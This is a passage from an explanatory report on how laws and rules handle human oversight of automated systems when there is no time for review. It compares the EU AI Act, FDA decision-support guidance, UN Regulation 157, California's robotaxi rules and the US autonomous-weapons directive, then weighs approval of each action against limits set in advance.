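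A car could also wait only 30 seconds for an answer before treating the signal as a four-way stop and crossing when its software judged the way clear. This would keep traffic moving, but the agent's approval would be optional, so Waymo would need good evidence that its cars can cross safely without it. The 7,000 crossings that day provide some evidence, although agents had confirmed some of them. Even if all 7,000 had been completed without a crash or an agent's help, the 3/n rule would exclude only crash rates above about 1 in 2,300 crossings.

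## What do laws require when there is no time for human review?

Few laws require a person to approve each urgent decision. Most instead require a way to stop the system, regulate the software more closely, or specify what the system must do if nobody responds. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), two sets of driving rules and the US military's policy on autonomous weapons.

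| Rules | Time limit | What happens when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | Overseers must be able to stop the system safely |
| FDA guidance on decision support | None, and "time-critical" has no definition | The software counts as a medical device |
| UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 seconds for the driver to respond | The car stops itself |
| California's robotaxi rules | 30 seconds to answer an emergency call, 2 minutes to redirect cars | The company has to redirect its cars |
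| US Directive 3000.09 | None | Some defensive weapons may fire while an operator supervises |

### Europe requires a stop button but sets no time

The AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They also need a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state.

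The article doesn't give overseers a minimum time to do any of this. Suppose an AI system adjusts how fast a pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. A nurse can press stop, but if she is with another patient, the pump may deliver a dangerous dose before she notices. Stopping the pump may also be dangerous, because a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug could collapse without it. To satisfy the words "safe state", a designer has to plan what the pump does after the nurse presses stop.

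Article 14 requires approval before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people by their faces from a distance. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

The article's meaning is less clear for a system that acts faster than anyone can intervene. On a strict reading, nobody can effectively oversee such a system, so a company couldn't lawfully sell it for a high-risk use. But under the article, oversight should also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and companies may build safeguards into the product. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this more flexible reading. In the excerpt published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it calls for built-in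 constraints that the system can't override, where appropriate. A maximum drug dose would be one such constraint. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create legal duties.

A technical standard may settle some of this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses titled "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Both are in a part on risk management, which suggests that companies would work out a reaction time for each risk instead of using one figure for every product. The draft also has a clause on overload, the problem Waymo's remote agents faced in the San Francisco blackout. DIN says public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026.

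None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
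| AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems covers the whole model line, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. A product whose stop button works too slowly could therefore stay on sale for years, although other safety laws would still apply to it.

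Many of the fastest machines fall outside Article 14. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, including factory robots, to a separate machinery safety law, and the Commission must add comparable AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. Cars were already under separate vehicle rules.

### In medicine, urgency brings software under regulation

Since 2016, US law has not counted software that advises clinicians as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

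A clinician can do that only if she has time. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion under the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA's second reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It grows in an emergency, when nobody has time to consider other information. It can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm.

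Software that fails the criterion is regulated as a medical device, not banned, and the FDA can require the company to test it and submit it for review before selling it. In effect, the FDA reviews the product in advance because doctors can't check each recommendation at the bedside.

The FDA's examples show where it draws the line:

| Not time-critical | Time-critical |
|---|---|
| Choosing care for chronic low back pain | Choosing care for acute back pain after an injury |
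| Estimating the risk of death in the 90 days after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery, to trigger immediate action |
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart disease | Predicting a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours |

Software in the left-hand column still has to satisfy the other criteria, or qualify for an exception, to escape regulation.

The FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the previous version dealt with urgency under the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it. The new version deals with urgency only under the fourth. The FDA now also chooses not to enforce the device rules against some software that fails the third criterion by giving a single recommendation, if only one is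 clinically appropriate. The software must still meet all the other criteria, so moving urgency to the fourth excludes urgent software from this leniency.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed and that the agency still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical. FDA officials gave some clues in a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software that warns of harm within 24 hours is not automatically a device, nor is software for intensive care, but an alarm for sepsis or stroke is.

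The sepsis example shows why a single number would be hard to choose. Some of the alerts described earlier came hours before clinicians placed their first order, but a doctor with 20 other patients may still have only two minutes to check the software's reasoning. The time available for review depends on both the illness and the ward, neither of which a software company controls.

The guidance is not binding, and companies may propose other ways to meet the criteria. The guidance also gives them a reason to understate a product's urgency. The FDA can ask for usability tests if it doubts that clinicians can really review the recommendations, but it has not said what those tests should measure. A sensible first measure would be how long clinicians take to review a recommendation on a busy shift.

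In the United States, giving a person a real opportunity for review can take software out of device regulation. But in the EU, a system can still be high-risk when a person is involved, according to the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. The European rule is harder to evade because a company gains nothing by adding a reviewer who has no time to review.

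### On the road, the car acts if nobody answers

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, normally gives the driver ten seconds to take over when the system can't continue. The system issues a warning called a transition demand, which must become stronger within four seconds, and it must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it can begin this manoeuvre at once.

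Ten seconds is well above the average takeover times reported in the previous section, but at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time and another 160 while stopping. When the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. At a constant 130 km/h, that means at least 520 metres before the event.

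The car can't hand control to the driver in time when a hazard appears 50 metres ahead. The regulation therefore requires the system to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent. The transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, is for situations in which the driver has time to help. This division is sensible, but it depends on the system recognising whether there is enough time.

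California's rules cover police officers, firefighters and other emergency officials who need a robotaxi to move. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, companies must maintain a dedicated phone line for these officials and fit their cars with a two-way voice link. Officials can also send an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out. Regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026 require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

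A 30-second limit would be a great improvement on the long holds that dispatchers faced during the blackout, but a company could answer in 20 seconds and still take half an hour to clear a junction. The two-minute rule is more useful in a large emergency, because one message covers every car in the area and nobody has to discuss them one by one. Neither limit covers how long a car may wait for its own remote agent, and those waits caused many of the stops that evening.

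### Weapons that fire under supervision

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement before the weapon starts selecting targets, so the directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though it is often described that way.

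US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it. It exempts certain defensive weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses enough missiles or drones at once to overwhelm the defences. To qualify, the weapon must target only objects, not people, and an operator must supervise it and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

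The exemption exists because approving each shot can take too long. If 20 missiles approach a ship within a minute, an operator who had to approve each shot would have three seconds for each, with no time to investigate a doubtful one. A supervisor with a stop command can keep the weapon from firing after the attack ends or from attacking a whole group of wrong targets, but is much less likely to prevent the first wrong shot.

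The directive partly makes up for this with limits set beforehand. A weapon must keep to the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get input from the operator before continuing. The military must also test it under realistic conditions.

Statements after the US–China talks in November 2026 were less specific. China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement included this. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each shot or that a person switches on a ship's defences before an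 attack. Until the governments say which they mean, nobody can tell whether a supervised defensive weapon would comply.

### Should a person approve every action?

Some people think a system should never take a serious action without a person's approval. They have a good argument when the action is irreversible, because a person may notice something the designers never considered, such as a child holding a toy gun, and refuse before any harm occurs. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes the time before an output takes effect as the critical window for preventing harm. Approval also identifies someone who made the decision and can be asked to explain it.

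Supporters of mandatory human review can accept that some decisions are too fast for it. They can reply that if nobody has time to decide whether to kill a person, a machine shouldn't decide either. The rule would then keep AI out of some uses altogether, which may be its main purpose.

Its main weakness is that waiting also has consequences. A car that needs permission to brake may hit a pedestrian, and a ship that needs permission for each shot may sink. When there is barely time for approval, people often give it too easily, as the experiments in the previous section showed. TechDispatch warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes and shouldn't be used to avoid accountability. It cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a system they could not really control. An employee with two seconds to approve a decision is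 in that position.

### Or should people set limits beforehand?

People can instead exercise their responsibility earlier, by setting limits on what the system may do, where, and for how long, as trading firms do. They can take weeks to decide on the limits, consult experts and test the result. Whoever set the limits and whoever chose to use the system within them are still accountable.

A limit can also give a supervisor enough time to be useful. If a system can do harm at a steady rate, and a person needs a certain time to notice and stop it, then

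highest safe rate = harm that is tolerable / time the person needs

Suppose the patient in the earlier example can tolerate 20 milligrams more of the drug than prescribed, and a nurse may need ten minutes to respond. If the pump can't exceed the prescribed rate by more than 2 milligrams a minute, she can stop it in time. The calculation should use a slow response time rather than an average one, and it doesn't work for harm that happens all at once, such as a collision.

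The weakness of this approach is that people have to foresee the situations in which the limits will apply. Uber's engineers had plenty of time to consider the one-second braking delay that made the Tempe crash worse. A limit may also exist only on paper, as Knight Capital's did. And when dozens of people have helped set the limits over several years, holding anyone responsible can be as hard as it is after a hurried approval.

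The choice between these positions should depend mainly on whether the system can safely wait for approval, as it can with most face-recognition matches. If waiting is dangerous, limits are the only practical form of control, and the company or army using the system should have to show that the limits work. The hardest cases are those where both waiting and acting can kill someone. The US directive's exemption for defensive weapons is easiest to defend because it is narrow. An incoming missile is easier to define in advance than an enemy soldier, and shooting down the wrong object will usually do less harm than shooting the wrong person. That argument gets weaker if the object might be a crewed aircraft.
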